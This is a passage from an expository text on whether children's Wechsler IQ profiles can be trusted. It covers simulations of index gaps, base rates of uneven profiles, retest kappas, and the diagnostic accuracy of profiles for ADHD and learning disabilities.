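The estimates in the tables come from the publisher's own five-factor model, so they don't depend on how that argument is resolved. They do depend on putting a general factor at the top and removing its contribution first. De Jong, who is otherwise critical of profiles, thinks that step is open to question. A vocabulary test is arguably the best measure of vocabulary even if it correlates highly with everything else. Some theories also have no general factor at all. In mutualism, for example, abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, and the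 general factor is just a summary of the resulting correlations. On that view, the 47% of the Working Memory index that the model assigns to the general factor could count as working memory too.

This is a good argument for reading an index as a level, but not for interpreting the profile. Subtracting the child's average removes most of what the indexes share, whatever the examiner calls it. Only the part of working memory that is separate from general ability can then make the child's working memory stand out from the rest, and specific variance and error also affect that difference.

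Some researchers think psychologists give factor analysis too much weight. Factor analysis describes how scores vary together across a population, and its results can be misleading if the model is wrong. Watkins and Canivez accept that their estimates depend on the model being roughly right, and that a case for or against a score also needs evidence about what the score predicts.

### De Jong's simulation

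De Jong wanted to know what a significant gap means for an individual child. Real test data can't show this directly, because nobody can observe a child's working memory apart from the child's scores. In a simulation, the researcher sets the abilities and so knows them.

The simulation used the factor model of the Dutch WISC-V, in which the general factor accounts for about 40% of the variance in the subtests, excluding the two for Processing Speed, and the broad abilities account for about 15%. Specific variance averages 31% across all ten subtests. De Jong simulated 1,000,000 children, each with 26 independent random values: one for the general factor, five for the broad abilities, ten for the specific parts of the subtests and ten for error. De Jong then weighted and added these values to get each child's ten subtest scores. Each index was the average of its two subtests, and the gap was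 the index minus the average of all ten subtests.

The table shows the sources of variation in those gaps. The last column shows how often a significant weakness on the index came with a weakness in the ability the index is named after.

| Index | Own ability | Specific to its two subtests | Error in its two subtests | Everything else | Weakness also present in the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
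| Verbal Comprehension | 48% | 21% | 13% | 18% | 67% |
| Visual Spatial | 30% | 25% | 19% | 27% | 55% |
| Fluid Reasoning | 9% | 49% | 15% | 28% | 43% |
| Working Memory | 30% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 59% |
| Processing Speed | 49% | 23% | 10% | 18% | 73% |

The separate part of each ability makes up a larger share of the gap than of the index itself, because the general factor is almost gone from the gap. That share is still below half in every case. "Everything else" is mainly the other eight subtests, which affect the gap because they are included in the average.

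The last column uses the Dutch manual's cutoffs for significance at the 5% level, which are 0.68 to 0.75 standard deviations, or about 10 to 11 index points. At the 1% level the figures were almost the same, with a low of 40% for Fluid Reasoning. De Jong gives the overall range as 40% to 74%. The results for strengths were practically identical.

In the other cases, the child had a significant weakness on the index but no matching weakness in the ability. Sometimes the child had a difficulty specific to one or both subtests, such as trouble with strings of digits but not with memory tasks in general. At the 5% level, such difficulties alone explained 7% of the weaknesses on Processing Speed and 17% of those on Fluid Reasoning. Error alone explained another 3% to 8%. The remaining 16% to 34% were mostly combinations of the two, such as a mild difficulty with one task and a score that was low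 by chance on the other.

An examiner could argue that the specific parts of Digit Span and Picture Span also measure memory, verbal in the first and visual in the second. When De Jong also counts a weakness confined to the specific parts as a match, the match rate rises to between 60% and 80%. But this makes more sense for the two memory subtests than for most of the others, whose specific parts have no accepted interpretation.

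The match rates also depend on the cutoff de Jong chose for a weak ability. A simulated child whose ability was 0.6 standard deviations below average counted as having no weakness, so some of the mismatches involved abilities that fell just short of the cutoff. The stricter significance level made little difference partly because de Jong raised the cutoff for the ability along with the cutoff for the index. If an examiner requires a larger gap but keeps the same definition of a weak ability, a larger share of the gaps will match a weak ability.

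One of de Jong's comparisons makes index gaps look less informative than they are. De Jong reports that about 30% of the simulated children without a weakness on an index still had one in the underlying ability, so an index weakness made an underlying weakness only 1.3 to 2.4 times as likely. These figures don't fit the method described in the paper. In a normal distribution, only about 25% of cases are 0.68 standard deviations or more below the mean, so the rate can't be around 30% in one group and higher in the other. If the rest of the paper's figures are right, the rate among children without an index weakness should be roughly 16% to 22%, and an index weakness makes an underlying one about two to five times as likely. That is useful information about a group of children, but not enough to be confident about an individual child.

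De Jong's results also assume that the five-factor model is correct, which de Jong doubts. A four-factor model might not change the results much, because its broad abilities also correlate highly. The American and Dutch editions divide their index scores similarly, so a simulation of the American test would probably give similar results.

The sample child's Working Memory score was 15.6 points below the child's own average. If the Dutch shares apply to this child, the best estimate is that about 4.6 of those points come from working memory itself, 5.5 from whatever is specific to Digit Span and Picture Span, 2.4 from error on those two subtests, and 3.2 from the other subtests. These are averages over many children with the same gap, and one child's breakdown could be very different. An examiner could reduce this uncertainty by giving more memory tests of different kinds. With four equally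 good memory subtests instead of two, working memory's share of the gap would rise from 30% to about 40%.

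## How often healthy people have uneven profiles

An uneven profile can be accurate and still be common. The sample child's 12-point gap between Verbal Comprehension and Fluid Reasoning is just large enough to be statistically significant if both indexes have a reliability of 0.92, but more than a third of children have a gap at least that wide between these two scores. For decades, many clinicians checked only whether a gap was larger than measurement error would explain, and if it was, they took it as a sign that something was wrong.

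### Significance and rarity

A difference is significant if measurement error alone would seldom produce it, and rare if few people have one as large. Significance depends only on how accurate the tests are. Rarity also depends on how much people's real abilities differ from one another, and so on the correlation between the tests. For two scores with the same standard deviation:

spread of differences in the population = standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

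The publisher's factor model implies that Verbal Comprehension and Fluid Reasoning correlate at about 0.59, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 13.6 points for the difference between the two scores. A 12-point gap is less than one standard deviation, and about 38% of children have a gap at least that large in either direction.

More reliable tests make significant differences more common. If two tests correlate at 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.80, about 17% of people will have a significant difference between them. This rises to 33% with reliabilities of 0.90 and 49% with 0.95. If the tests were perfectly accurate, every difference would be significant. Matarazzo and Herman, in *Base Rate Data for the WAIS-R*, examined the gap between verbal and performance IQ in the norm sample of 1,880 adults for an earlier Wechsler test. The test measured the gap very reliably, and large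 gaps were still common among these normal adults.

Caruso and colleagues give an example using their uncorrelated versions of the WISC-III indexes. A child scores 100 on the verbal component and 80 on the perceptual one. The difference is significant at the 5% level, but 35.5% of the norm sample had a difference at least as large, so an examiner who recommended extra help because of it would have to recommend it for over a third of all children. With ordinary index scores the figure would be nearer 12%, because correlated scores lie closer together. Joseph Glutting, one of the paper's authors, had already argued from base rates in 1997 that a feature many ordinary children share is poor evidence of a disorder, however accurately it is measured.

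### Many comparisons at once

Most examiners look at the whole profile, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. If someone runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten subtests allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and if those were independent, the probability would be about 90%.

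Pairwise comparisons among ten subtests aren't independent, because each subtest appears in nine of the pairs. An unlucky Digit Span score can produce several false alarms in one child, while another child has none. If a child's ten abilities are exactly equal and the subtests are equally reliable, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 63% when each pair is tested at the .05 level. For five indexes, which form ten pairs, it is about 29%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model with many domain scores.

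A gap that is rare for one particular pair of indexes is more common when an examiner checks every pair. In the factor model, only about 5% of children have a gap as wide as the sample child's 29 points between Visual Spatial and Working Memory, but about a third have a gap at least that wide between some pair of indexes. The second figure is the relevant one here because the examiner noticed this pair for having the widest gap of the ten.

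### Simulating whole profiles

Ipsative scores depend on one another because they sum to zero, so an examiner can't work out what share of people have two or three "weaknesses" by multiplying the probability of each.

Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault (2007), in *Estimating percentage of population exhibiting abnormally low scores and score differences*, used simulation to estimate how common low scores and uneven profiles are. Their program takes the correlations between the tests in a battery, draws independent random numbers for each simulated person, and combines them so that the resulting scores correlate as the real ones do. It then counts how many people have a given number of low scores, large deviations from their own average, or large differences between pairs of scores. Because the program generates each person's whole profile together, the counts account for any dependence between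 the scores.

Suppose an examiner calls an index score abnormal if it falls below the 5th percentile. If the four indexes on a test were independent, 18.5% of people would have at least one abnormal score and 1.4% would have two or more. Crawford and colleagues used the actual correlations between the indexes of the WAIS-III, an adult Wechsler test, and got 13.2% and 4.6%. Because the indexes are correlated, fewer people have any abnormal score, but those who have one are more likely to have another.

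*Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population* (Carroll, Odland and colleagues, 2011) applied the same kind of simulation to the next edition, the WAIS-IV.

| Feature of the profile | Share of normal adults |
|---|---|
| Two indexes at least 15 points apart | 49% |
| Two indexes at least 20 points apart | 35% |
| Two indexes at least 25 points apart | 16% |
| At least one subtest 3 points below the person's own average | 78% |
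| At least two subtests 3 points below it | 47% |
| At least one subtest 4 points below it | 61% |
| At least one subtest 5 points below it | 25% |

The index figures may be too low. Four indexes would have to correlate at about 0.7 with one another to produce them, but the children's indexes correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.6 in the publisher's model. If the adult indexes correlate as weakly, gaps of 15 or 20 points are more common than the table shows.

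Kaufman counted a subtest as a relative weakness if the score was about three points below the person's own average, and 78% of these adults have at least one. On a battery of ten subtests, measurement error alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in only about one person in six. Most of these weaknesses therefore probably involve real but normal differences in how well the person does the tasks.

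Carroll and colleagues recommend that examiners form specific hypotheses before they look at the scores. This matters a lot for the sample child, whose Working Memory score is 15.6 points below the average of the five indexes. In the factor model, about 5% of children have a Working Memory score that far below their own average, but about a quarter have at least one index that far below it. The 5% figure is right if the examiner decided to ask about working memory in advance because of the teacher's complaint, but a quarter is closer if the examiner saw the low score first and then remembered the complaint.

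### How much scatter is normal

The simplest measure of scatter is the gap between a person's highest and lowest subtest scores. In the publisher's WISC-V model, the ten main subtests correlate at about 0.38 on average, which implies an average gap of about 7 points. A typical child might score 13 on one subtest and 6 on another, and about 90% of children score higher than 6.

Hurks, Hendriksen and colleagues (2013), in *Normal variability of children's scaled scores*, measured the gaps between subtest scores in 1,039 healthy children aged four to seven who took the Dutch version of Wechsler's preschool test. Large gaps were common. Gaps were wider in children with higher IQs or a higher best subtest score, and boys tended to have slightly more scatter than girls. The researchers concluded that treating scatter as a sign of abnormality is an oversimplification.

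The gap between a child's highest and lowest subtest scores tends to grow with the highest score, partly because of how the gap is measured. A child whose highest score is 9 can't have a gap of more than 8, because the scale stops at 1. A child whose highest score is 18 can have a gap of up to 17, and will usually score closer to the mean on other subtests, since few children do that well on everything. *WISC-III Subtest Scatter as a Function of Highest Subtest Scaled Score* (Schinka et al., 1997) therefore gives separate frequencies for each value of the highest score. An examiner who uses one table for all children will classify too many bright children's profiles as unusual.

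Results for adults are similar. In *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile in adult with and without attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder*, even the adults without the disorder typically had discrepancies between their index scores, and 20% of them had "abnormal" scatter.

These rates also matter for interpreting the full-scale IQ. Fiorello, Hale and colleagues advised examiners to give it less weight when a person's index scores differ significantly. In *Does Scatter Matter?*, Slaughter studied 1,211 people evaluated at a university clinic and found significant scatter on the WAIS-IV indexes in 616 of them. Examiners who followed the advice would give the IQ less weight for about half of these people, although Slaughter found that it still predicted academic achievement in those with scatter.

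### Macmann and Barnett's simulation

Kaufman compared a good examiner to a detective who works out what lies behind the scores. In *Myth of the Master Detective*, Macmann and Barnett (1997) tested whether the WISC-III was reliable enough for this kind of interpretation. They simulated children's scores from the publisher's own reliability figures and applied Kaufman's rules to them.

They considered three sources of error. The first was content sampling, meaning that a child might have done better or worse on a different but equally good set of questions. The second was time sampling, or day-to-day changes, and the third combined the two. For each source they generated two independent samples of 5,000 cases, or 30,000 in all.

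The design was a best case for Kaufman's method because it left out examiners' scoring mistakes and practice effects, both of which add error in real testing. Even so, Macmann and Barnett concluded that examiners could not confidently interpret verbal-performance differences, index differences or ipsative subtest patterns, because decisions based on them were too unreliable.

An examiner who follows Kaufman's method will usually find something to explain, because most people score well below their own average on at least one subtest. Kaufman's lists of shared abilities then give the examiner several explanations for each low score.

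Suppose an examiner considers three explanations for a child's low Digit Span score (poor short-term memory, poor attention and discomfort with numbers) and all three are wrong. If each still has an independent 30% chance of seeming to fit the child's school records, the examiner will find apparent support for at least one of them 66% of the time. Even a conscientious examiner who checks every hypothesis against the records can therefore end up with a convincing story about almost any profile.

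The simulation didn't include teachers' reports, classroom behavior or further tests, so it couldn't measure how often an examiner would use such evidence to reject a false lead. It does show that the scores alone are a poor starting point. The publisher's reliability figures also can't show whether real children keep the same strengths and weaknesses, because that requires testing them again.

### Do rarity tables solve the problem?

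Kaufman's side can reply that a trained examiner checks how common a difference is before interpreting it. That is a fair description of the method. Caruso and colleagues list Kaufman among those already recommending this check in 1976, and the WISC-III manual had separate tables for the significance and frequency of differences. Pearson's WAIS-IV manual warns that a statistically significant difference may not be clinically significant. It cites a guideline from Jerome Sattler, who wrote a standard textbook on assessment, that a difference is unusual if less than 15% of the norm sample has one as large.

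A table like that works for one comparison chosen in advance. If an examiner applies the 15% rule to all ten pairs of WISC-V indexes, about 60% of children will have at least one "unusual" gap. Tables for the whole profile limit these false alarms. The 2016 book by Kaufman and colleagues has a chapter on WISC-V scatter, with tables for the gap between the highest and lowest index and for how many significant strengths and weaknesses would be unusual. Crawford's programs serve a similar purpose for earlier editions.

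An examiner can't learn what a profile means from how rare it is. The usual cutoffs of 5%, 10% or 15% are conventions, and they aren't based on evidence that children beyond them have more problems. Caruso and colleagues accept that a practitioner might choose a cutoff according to the resources available for helping children. Some conditions also need attention even though they are common. Short-sighted children, for example, need glasses.

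The rarity of a profile is a poor guide to whether a child has a disorder. In the publisher's model, only about 4% of children have all five index scores within 10 points of one another, while about a third have a range at least as large as the sample child's 29 points. Flat profiles are therefore much rarer than ranges that large, but no examiner would diagnose a disorder from a flat profile. A particular uneven profile is a warning sign only if it is more common in children who have the disorder than in those who don't.

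## Whether strengths and weaknesses reappear on retesting

Advice based on a profile usually has to last for years. If an examiner tells a school to teach the sample child with diagrams because of weak working memory, teachers may follow that advice until the next full evaluation, which American schools typically give children in special education every three years. A weakness that disappears within a few months can't justify a plan that long, even if the scores described the child accurately on the day. Watkins and Canivez quote a 1977 book by Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow, who studied how to match teaching to pupils and thought long-term advice should be based on aptitudes "likely to remain stable for months, if not years".

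The obvious check is to test the same children twice and see whether the same strengths and weaknesses come back.

### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

Most children have no weakness on any given subtest, so two testings will agree about most children even if the weaknesses they find are random. Suppose 200 children take a battery twice, and each testing finds a weakness on Digit Span in 20 of them. If those weaknesses are random, only about 2 children will show one both times, but the testings will still agree about roughly 164 of the 200, because about 162 will show no weakness either time.

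| | Weakness at second test | No weakness at second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness at first test | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| No weakness at first test | 16 | 164 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The testings agree about 168 of the 200 children, or 84%. But if the two results were unrelated, they would still agree about 82%, because on average 2 children would show the weakness twice by luck and 162 would show it neither time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

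kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The low value is appropriate here because only 4 of the 20 children with a weakness showed it again.

On the scale that Watkins and Canivez use, any kappa below 0.40 is poor, but on another common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are rated fair.

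### The WISC-III retest study

For their 2004 study, Watkins and Canivez asked 2,000 randomly chosen school psychologists for scores from recent re-evaluations. They received 667 cases, of which 579 included scores on all ten main WISC-III subtests from both testings. The children were about 9 at the first testing and 12 at the second, an average of 2.8 years later. About 63% had a learning disability diagnosis at the start.

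The researchers then followed Kaufman's published rules exactly to classify each of 66 abilities as a strength, a weakness or average for each child. Twelve of these abilities depended on a single subtest and 54 on a combination of subtests.

| What they classified at both testings | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 12 single subtests | median 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| 54 combinations of subtests | median −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.14) |
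| 10 gaps between composites or measures of scatter | median 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) |
| Full-scale IQ below 70 | 0.52 |
| Reading score below 85 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics score below 85 | 0.51 |

Of the 76 kappas in the first three rows, seven were statistically significant, and one of those was negative. About four would be significant by chance alone.

On the ten main subtests, the rules produced an average of 3.3 weaknesses and 2.8 strengths per child. The 145 children who took all twelve subtests had about seven findings each at the first testing. At the second testing, an examiner would have found about as many, but most would have been different.

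The last three rows of the table are level claims, and they were much more stable on retesting. Diagnoses were more stable still, with a kappa of 0.75 for learning disability and 0.91 for intellectual disability. The comparison favors diagnoses a bit, though, because the team making the second diagnosis probably had the first one on file.

### Later editions and common profile types

Results from later editions are less extreme. In two school districts, 344 students took the WISC-IV twice, about 2.8 years apart. The correlations between the two testings were 0.65 to 0.76 for the four indexes and 0.82 for the full-scale IQ. Depending on the index, between 29% and 44% of scores changed by 10 points or more. So an index score at age 9 is only a rough guide to the same score at 12, and the difference between two indexes is usually even less stable.

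A neuropsychological clinic tested 225 patients twice on the WISC-V, an average of 2.6 years apart. Only Verbal Comprehension, Visual Spatial and the full-scale IQ had retest correlations above 0.80. Differences between scores correlated much less across the two testings, averaging 0.26 for subtests and 0.36 for composites. Agreement between the testings on which patients had unusually large differences or unusual scatter was also limited, with kappas from 0.03 to 0.49.

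The overall type of profile might last even if single strengths and weaknesses are unstable. Borsuk, Watkins and Canivez (2006), in *Long-Term Stability of Membership in a Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children–Third Edition*, tested this with 585 students from the same collection of cases. Earlier researchers had sorted the WISC-III norm sample into eight common profile types. Borsuk and colleagues matched each student's ten subtest scores to the most similar type, and put students who resembled none of the eight into a ninth, "unusual" group.

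The overall kappa was 0.39, and 303 of the 585 students changed type on retesting. Agreement was much better than for single strengths and weaknesses, but the types differ mainly in level, with average IQs from 71 to 126. The type with the lowest average IQ was the most stable, and its kappa of 0.51 is close to the 0.52 for an IQ below 70.

There is some evidence that shape persisted as well. Two of the types had similar average IQs, 88 and 86, but opposite patterns. Students in the larger type scored 12 points lower on verbal IQ than on performance IQ, while those in the smaller type scored 8 points higher. The kappa for the smaller type was 0.36. If shape didn't last at all, students would be divided between these two types at random on retesting, and that kappa couldn't be much above 0.27 even if nobody's level changed.

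Students with unusual profiles, the group that should interest a clinician most, had the lowest kappa, 0.26. Only about a third of them had an unusual profile again on retesting.

### Regression to the mean

Wide gaps usually shrink on retesting. Among children who show a very wide gap, more have had luck that widened it than luck that narrowed it, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next testing. This is regression to the mean, and real changes in ability between the testings add to it. If gaps average zero across children and vary as much the second time as the first, then:

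expected second gap = retest correlation × first gap

In their 2018 review, McGill, Dombrowski and Canivez give the example of an index that leads by 28 points. It has a 98% probability of being the highest again on retesting, but only a 6% probability of leading by that much again. If the second lead follows a normal distribution, these figures imply an average of about 16 points and a standard deviation of about 8. A lead of zero is then about two standard deviations below the average, and a lead of 28 is about one and a half above it. An examiner can therefore be confident about which ability will be highest and still badly overestimate the gap.

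The sample child's 29-point gap between Visual Spatial and Working Memory might shrink more than that. If composite differences correlate at 0.36 between the two tests, the WISC-V clinic's average, the best estimate of the gap on retesting is 10 points. Visual Spatial would still be higher than Working Memory in a little over three quarters of such cases, but the gap would be at least 29 points in only about 9%.

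### Do the near-zero kappas go too far?

A defender of profiles can object that sorting children into "strength", "weakness" and "average" loses information. *Long-Term Stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children–Third Edition* (Canivez and Watkins, 1998) provides the best support for this objection. It kept the gap between verbal and performance IQ as a number for all 667 students, and the gap correlated at 0.62 between the two testings. This is believable because each IQ had a retest correlation of 0.87, and the formula for the reliability of a difference score gives 0.62 if the two IQs correlate with each other at 0.66.

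The gap still changed by more than 10 points for 35% of students, while full-scale IQ changed that much for only 13%. But a correlation of 0.62 means that much of the gap lasted. When the same researchers later labeled gaps of 11 points or more in 579 of these students, the kappa was −0.01, which is about the agreement expected by chance.

The cutoff explains part of the contrast. If a child has a 12-point gap at the first testing, the expected gap at the second is 0.62 × 12, or about 7 points. The same score will most likely still be the higher one, but a 7-point gap is below the cutoff, so an examiner would record that the gap had disappeared.

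But it can't explain all of the contrast. The published changes imply that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With a correlation of 0.62 and roughly normal scores, the 11-point label should have a kappa of about 0.2, or about 0.3 if it also records which IQ was higher. Sampling error in a group of 579 is about 0.04, so a result of −0.01 is much too low for sampling error to explain. It is hard to see how both results can be right, and the 2004 paper doesn't discuss the mismatch.

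Single subtests have the same problem. Their median retest correlation in the 1998 analysis was 0.68. If they correlated with one another about as much as the WISC-V subtests do, their ipsative scores should have a reliability of nearly 0.5, and the strength and weakness labels should have a kappa of around 0.2. The reported kappa was 0.02. Bad days and different examiners can't explain the gap, because their effects are already included in the retest correlations. The published kappas therefore probably understate how much of a profile lasts.

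A correction of that size would help the defenders less than it might seem, because a kappa of 0.2 means that only about a quarter of subtest weaknesses return. About three in four children would have a plan based on a weakness that the next examiner doesn't find. Large gaps between composites are more stable, because their direction usually lasts, though their size doesn't.

### Changing abilities and unusual samples

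Kaufman had also objected in 1994 that a child's abilities can really change over three years, so a retest study can't show whether the profile changed because the test is unreliable or because the child developed.

Children's relative standing changes. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies with 87,408 participants. Stability was low before school age, rose quickly during childhood and leveled off in late adolescence. For 20-year-olds retested after five years, the average correlation was 0.76. For children, the correlation reached 0.80, the researchers' minimum for decisions about individuals, only after age 7 and only over short intervals.

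Watkins and Canivez reply that profiles were no more stable in students retested within two years (median kappa 0.019) than in the others (0.017), and that average IQs hardly moved. Neither point is very strong. Only 66 students were retested within two years, and even they waited 1.7 years on average. Average scores can also stay the same while individual children's scores rise and fall.

The WISC-R provides better evidence. McDermott's team found near-chance agreement between test and retest among 303 randomly selected children. Borsuk and colleagues report that what appears to be the same group was mostly retested after three to five weeks. A child's relative abilities seldom change in a month. Practice can shift a profile in that time because it raises performance scores more than verbal scores, but it shifts most children's profiles in the same direction.

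Why a weakness disappears on retesting matters less to the child's teachers than to researchers, because advice based on it no longer fits the child either way. The advice was wrong from the start if the weakness was an error, or is out of date if the child outgrew it. Testing more often would help only with outdated advice.

The samples are also a fair concern, because almost all the children in the WISC-III studies had disabilities. The studies also omit children who left special education before the re-evaluation, and these may well be the ones who changed most. Profiles were unstable in the random WISC-R group too, but they might still last longer in some populations.

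Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2021), in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, found more stability in 114 students from a German program for the gifted. The students were about 14 years old, had an average IQ of 117, and took the same test twice, six months apart. For the six abilities with enough strengths or weaknesses to analyze, kappa ranged from 0.23 for verbal ability to 0.58 for creativity, with a median of 0.32.

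The researchers think kappa understates agreement when most people fall into one category, as they do here, so they also calculated Cramér's V, another measure of agreement. Its median across the six abilities was 0.38, not much higher than kappa.

Giftedness is only one possible reason for the better result. These students were also older than the WISC-III children and were retested much sooner, and their scores each combined several subtests. Even so, many strengths and weaknesses didn't last. If 15% of such students had a weakness in a given ability, a kappa of 0.32 would mean that about 42% of those with the weakness showed it again six months later.

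## Whether profiles identify disorders or guide treatment

Psychologists interpret profiles mainly to diagnose disorders and to decide how to teach or treat a child. A strength or weakness must persist over time to be useful for either purpose, but persistence isn't enough. Eye color, for example, is easy to record and rarely changes, but it can't be used to diagnose an attention disorder. Supporters of diagnostic profiles usually cite differences between the average scores of children with and without a disorder, and some of those differences are large.

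### Group averages and individual children

In *ADHD, Subtypes and Cognitive Performance*, Lavigne-Cerván, Collado-Valero and colleagues (2026) gave the WISC-V to 132 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 56 without it, all from one private clinic in Málaga, Spain. The researchers checked the diagnoses by interview and assigned children to groups before giving the test. The table shows the average scores, adjusted for age and sex.

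| Index | Children without ADHD | Children with ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal Comprehension | 102.1 | 99.8 |
| Visual Spatial | 101.7 | 98.8 |
| Fluid Reasoning | 102.0 | 99.5 |
| Working Memory | 101.6 | 90.0 |
| Processing Speed | 99.4 | 89.6 |

The groups differ little on the first three indexes, but by about 12 points on Working Memory and about 10 on Processing Speed, much more than chance would explain. The sample child, who scored 82 on Working Memory and 95 on Processing Speed, partly fits the pattern.

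But individual children vary a lot around these averages. The paper gives standard deviations of only 1 to 2 points, but these are almost certainly standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average. Converting them gives a standard deviation of about 12 points for Working Memory in each group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of the children with ADHD scored 85 or higher, which is within the ordinary range, and about one in six of the children without ADHD scored below the ADHD group's average. A cutoff halfway between the two averages, at about 96, would misclassify 31% of each group.

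Testing more children would measure the difference between the group averages more precisely, but the groups' scores would overlap just as much. In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) criticize supporters of pattern of strengths and weaknesses (PSW) methods for treating group differences as evidence of diagnostic accuracy. One example is a study by Feifer and colleagues, who sorted 283 elementary school students into reading disability groups and a comparison group and reported that the groups had different cognitive profiles. Feifer's team had used PSW methods to form the disability groups, so some difference in profiles was likely. Beaujean and colleagues think the team should have asked whether the cognitive scores could identify a child with a reading disability, and whether they could do so better than a reading test.

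### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three figures describe how well a sign, such as a particular profile, identifies a condition:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who show the sign.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't show it.
- Positive predictive value is the share of people with the sign who have the condition.

Suppose an examiner uses a profile with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80 on 1,000 children, 10% of whom have a learning disability. According to Beaujean and colleagues, 10% is roughly the American base rate.

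| | Learning disability | No learning disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the profile | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Doesn't show it | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 children with the profile, only 60 have a learning disability, so the positive predictive value is 25%. The profile is right about more than half of the children with a disability and most of those without one, but there are nine times as many children without one, and a fifth of them is a large number. In general:

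positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Overall accuracy can be misleading when a condition is rare. This profile classifies 780 of the 1,000 children correctly, but an examiner who never diagnosed anyone would classify 900 correctly.

The same profile is also more useful where the base rate is higher. If 40% of the children referred to a clinic have a learning disability, the positive predictive value rises to 67%, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Specificity may well be lower at a clinic, however, because children whom teachers refer for other reasons often have low scores too.

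### Classification rates in the ADHD study

Lavigne-Cerván and colleagues also tried to classify individual children. They used logistic regression, which uses a child's scores to estimate the probability that the child belongs to one group. An equation with Working Memory and Processing Speed classified 75.5% of the children correctly. Another used the Cognitive Proficiency Index, which combines those two abilities, and classified 76.6% correctly.

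However, 70% of the children in the study had ADHD, so labeling every child as having it would have been right 70% of the time. The two equations classified only ten and twelve more of the 188 children correctly than this would have.

The paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, but its second equation allows a rough estimate. The equation gives a probability of ADHD above 50% to any child with a Cognitive Proficiency score below about 103, which is slightly above average. If the researchers used the customary cutoff of 50%, sensitivity was about 90% and specificity only about 42%. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of 76%, very close to the published figure. In a population where 10% of children have ADHD, only about 15% of those scoring below about 103 would have it. A cutoff score halfway between the group averages would raise that to about 21%.

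The sample child's Cognitive Proficiency score would be about 86. The equation then gives an 82% probability of ADHD, mostly because a high proportion of the children in the study had ADHD. With a base rate of 10%, the same score implies a probability of about 18%.

The researchers measured the equations' classification accuracy only on the 188 children whose scores they had used to fit them, which usually makes accuracy look better than it is. Because the equations had only one or two predictors, the exaggeration is probably small.

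The study's choice of children is a bigger problem. The researchers started with about 502 clinical reports and excluded 276 because the children had other conditions. Examiners often have to decide whether a child has ADHD, a learning disability, autism or some combination, and the study left those cases out. Children with developmental coordination disorder, which affects movement, also tend to score low on working memory and processing speed. The researchers call for research on whether the pattern is specific to ADHD, and they recommend the WISC-V only as a supplement to a full assessment.

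They had less success telling two forms of ADHD apart. Even using the child's age and sex, their equations separated the inattentive form from the combined form, which also involves hyperactivity, with 67% accuracy. Always guessing the inattentive form would have been right 57% of the time.

The same two abilities appear in research on learning disabilities. In *Intelligence measures as diagnostic tools for children with specific learning disabilities*, Giofrè, Toffalini and colleagues (2017) studied 1,383 children with such disabilities. They regarded the gap between the General Ability Index, which leaves out working memory and processing speed, and the Cognitive Proficiency Index as an effective diagnostic sign. This evidence supports the defenders. But if low cognitive proficiency is a sign of both ADHD and learning disabilities, it can suggest that a child has some difficulty without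 showing which one.

### Named profiles and scatter

Psychologists have long looked for patterns of subtest scores that would identify a disorder. The ACID profile consists of low scores on Arithmetic, Coding, Information and Digit Span, while the SCAD profile replaces Information with Symbol Search. Both became popular as possible signs of learning and attention problems.

*The Incidence and Utility of the ACID, ACIDS, and SCAD Profiles* (1995) reports how often these patterns occurred in a large group of children whom schools or clinics had referred for evaluation. ACID was more common in some clinical groups than in the norm sample, but few children in any group had it, so its sensitivity was low. SCAD occurred more often than ACID, but no more often in the clinical groups than in the norm sample. Finding SCAD in a child therefore gives an examiner no added reason to suspect a disorder.

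A third pattern did better in at least one study. Alexander Bannatyne proposed that children with learning disabilities do best on spatial subtests, less well on conceptual ones and worst on those that involve sequences. Moura (2019) describes a 1993 study by Prifitera and Dersh, who found this pattern in 47% of children with ADHD and 13.6% of the norm sample. More than half of the children with ADHD therefore didn't have the pattern. If 10% of the children tested had ADHD, about 28% of those with the pattern would have the disorder, which is close to the result of the worked example above.

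Watkins, Kush and Schaefer tested another combination of WISC-III subtests in *Diagnostic utility of the learning disability index*, comparing 2,053 students with learning disabilities to students without them. Given a random pair of students, one from each group, an examiner using the index would correctly identify the one with a disability 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

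Scatter was no better for diagnosis. In *Diagnostic utility of the number of WISC-III subtests deviating from mean performance*, Watkins and Worrell (2000) counted how many of each student's subtest scores were far from the student's own average. The count identified learning disabilities about as well as chance, as one would expect if most healthy children also have uneven profiles.

### Accuracy of PSW methods

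A PSW method is harder to test than a named profile, because no blood test or brain scan can show which children have a learning disability. Several researchers have used simulations instead. They count a simulated child as disabled if the child's true abilities meet the method's criteria, then add measurement error to see whether an examiner would identify the same children.

In 2012, Stuebing and colleagues used simulated data to test three methods that identify learning disabilities from patterns of strengths and weaknesses (PSW). All three were very good at ruling out a disability, but only 1% to 2% of the simulated children met the criteria, and the methods were much less accurate for those children.

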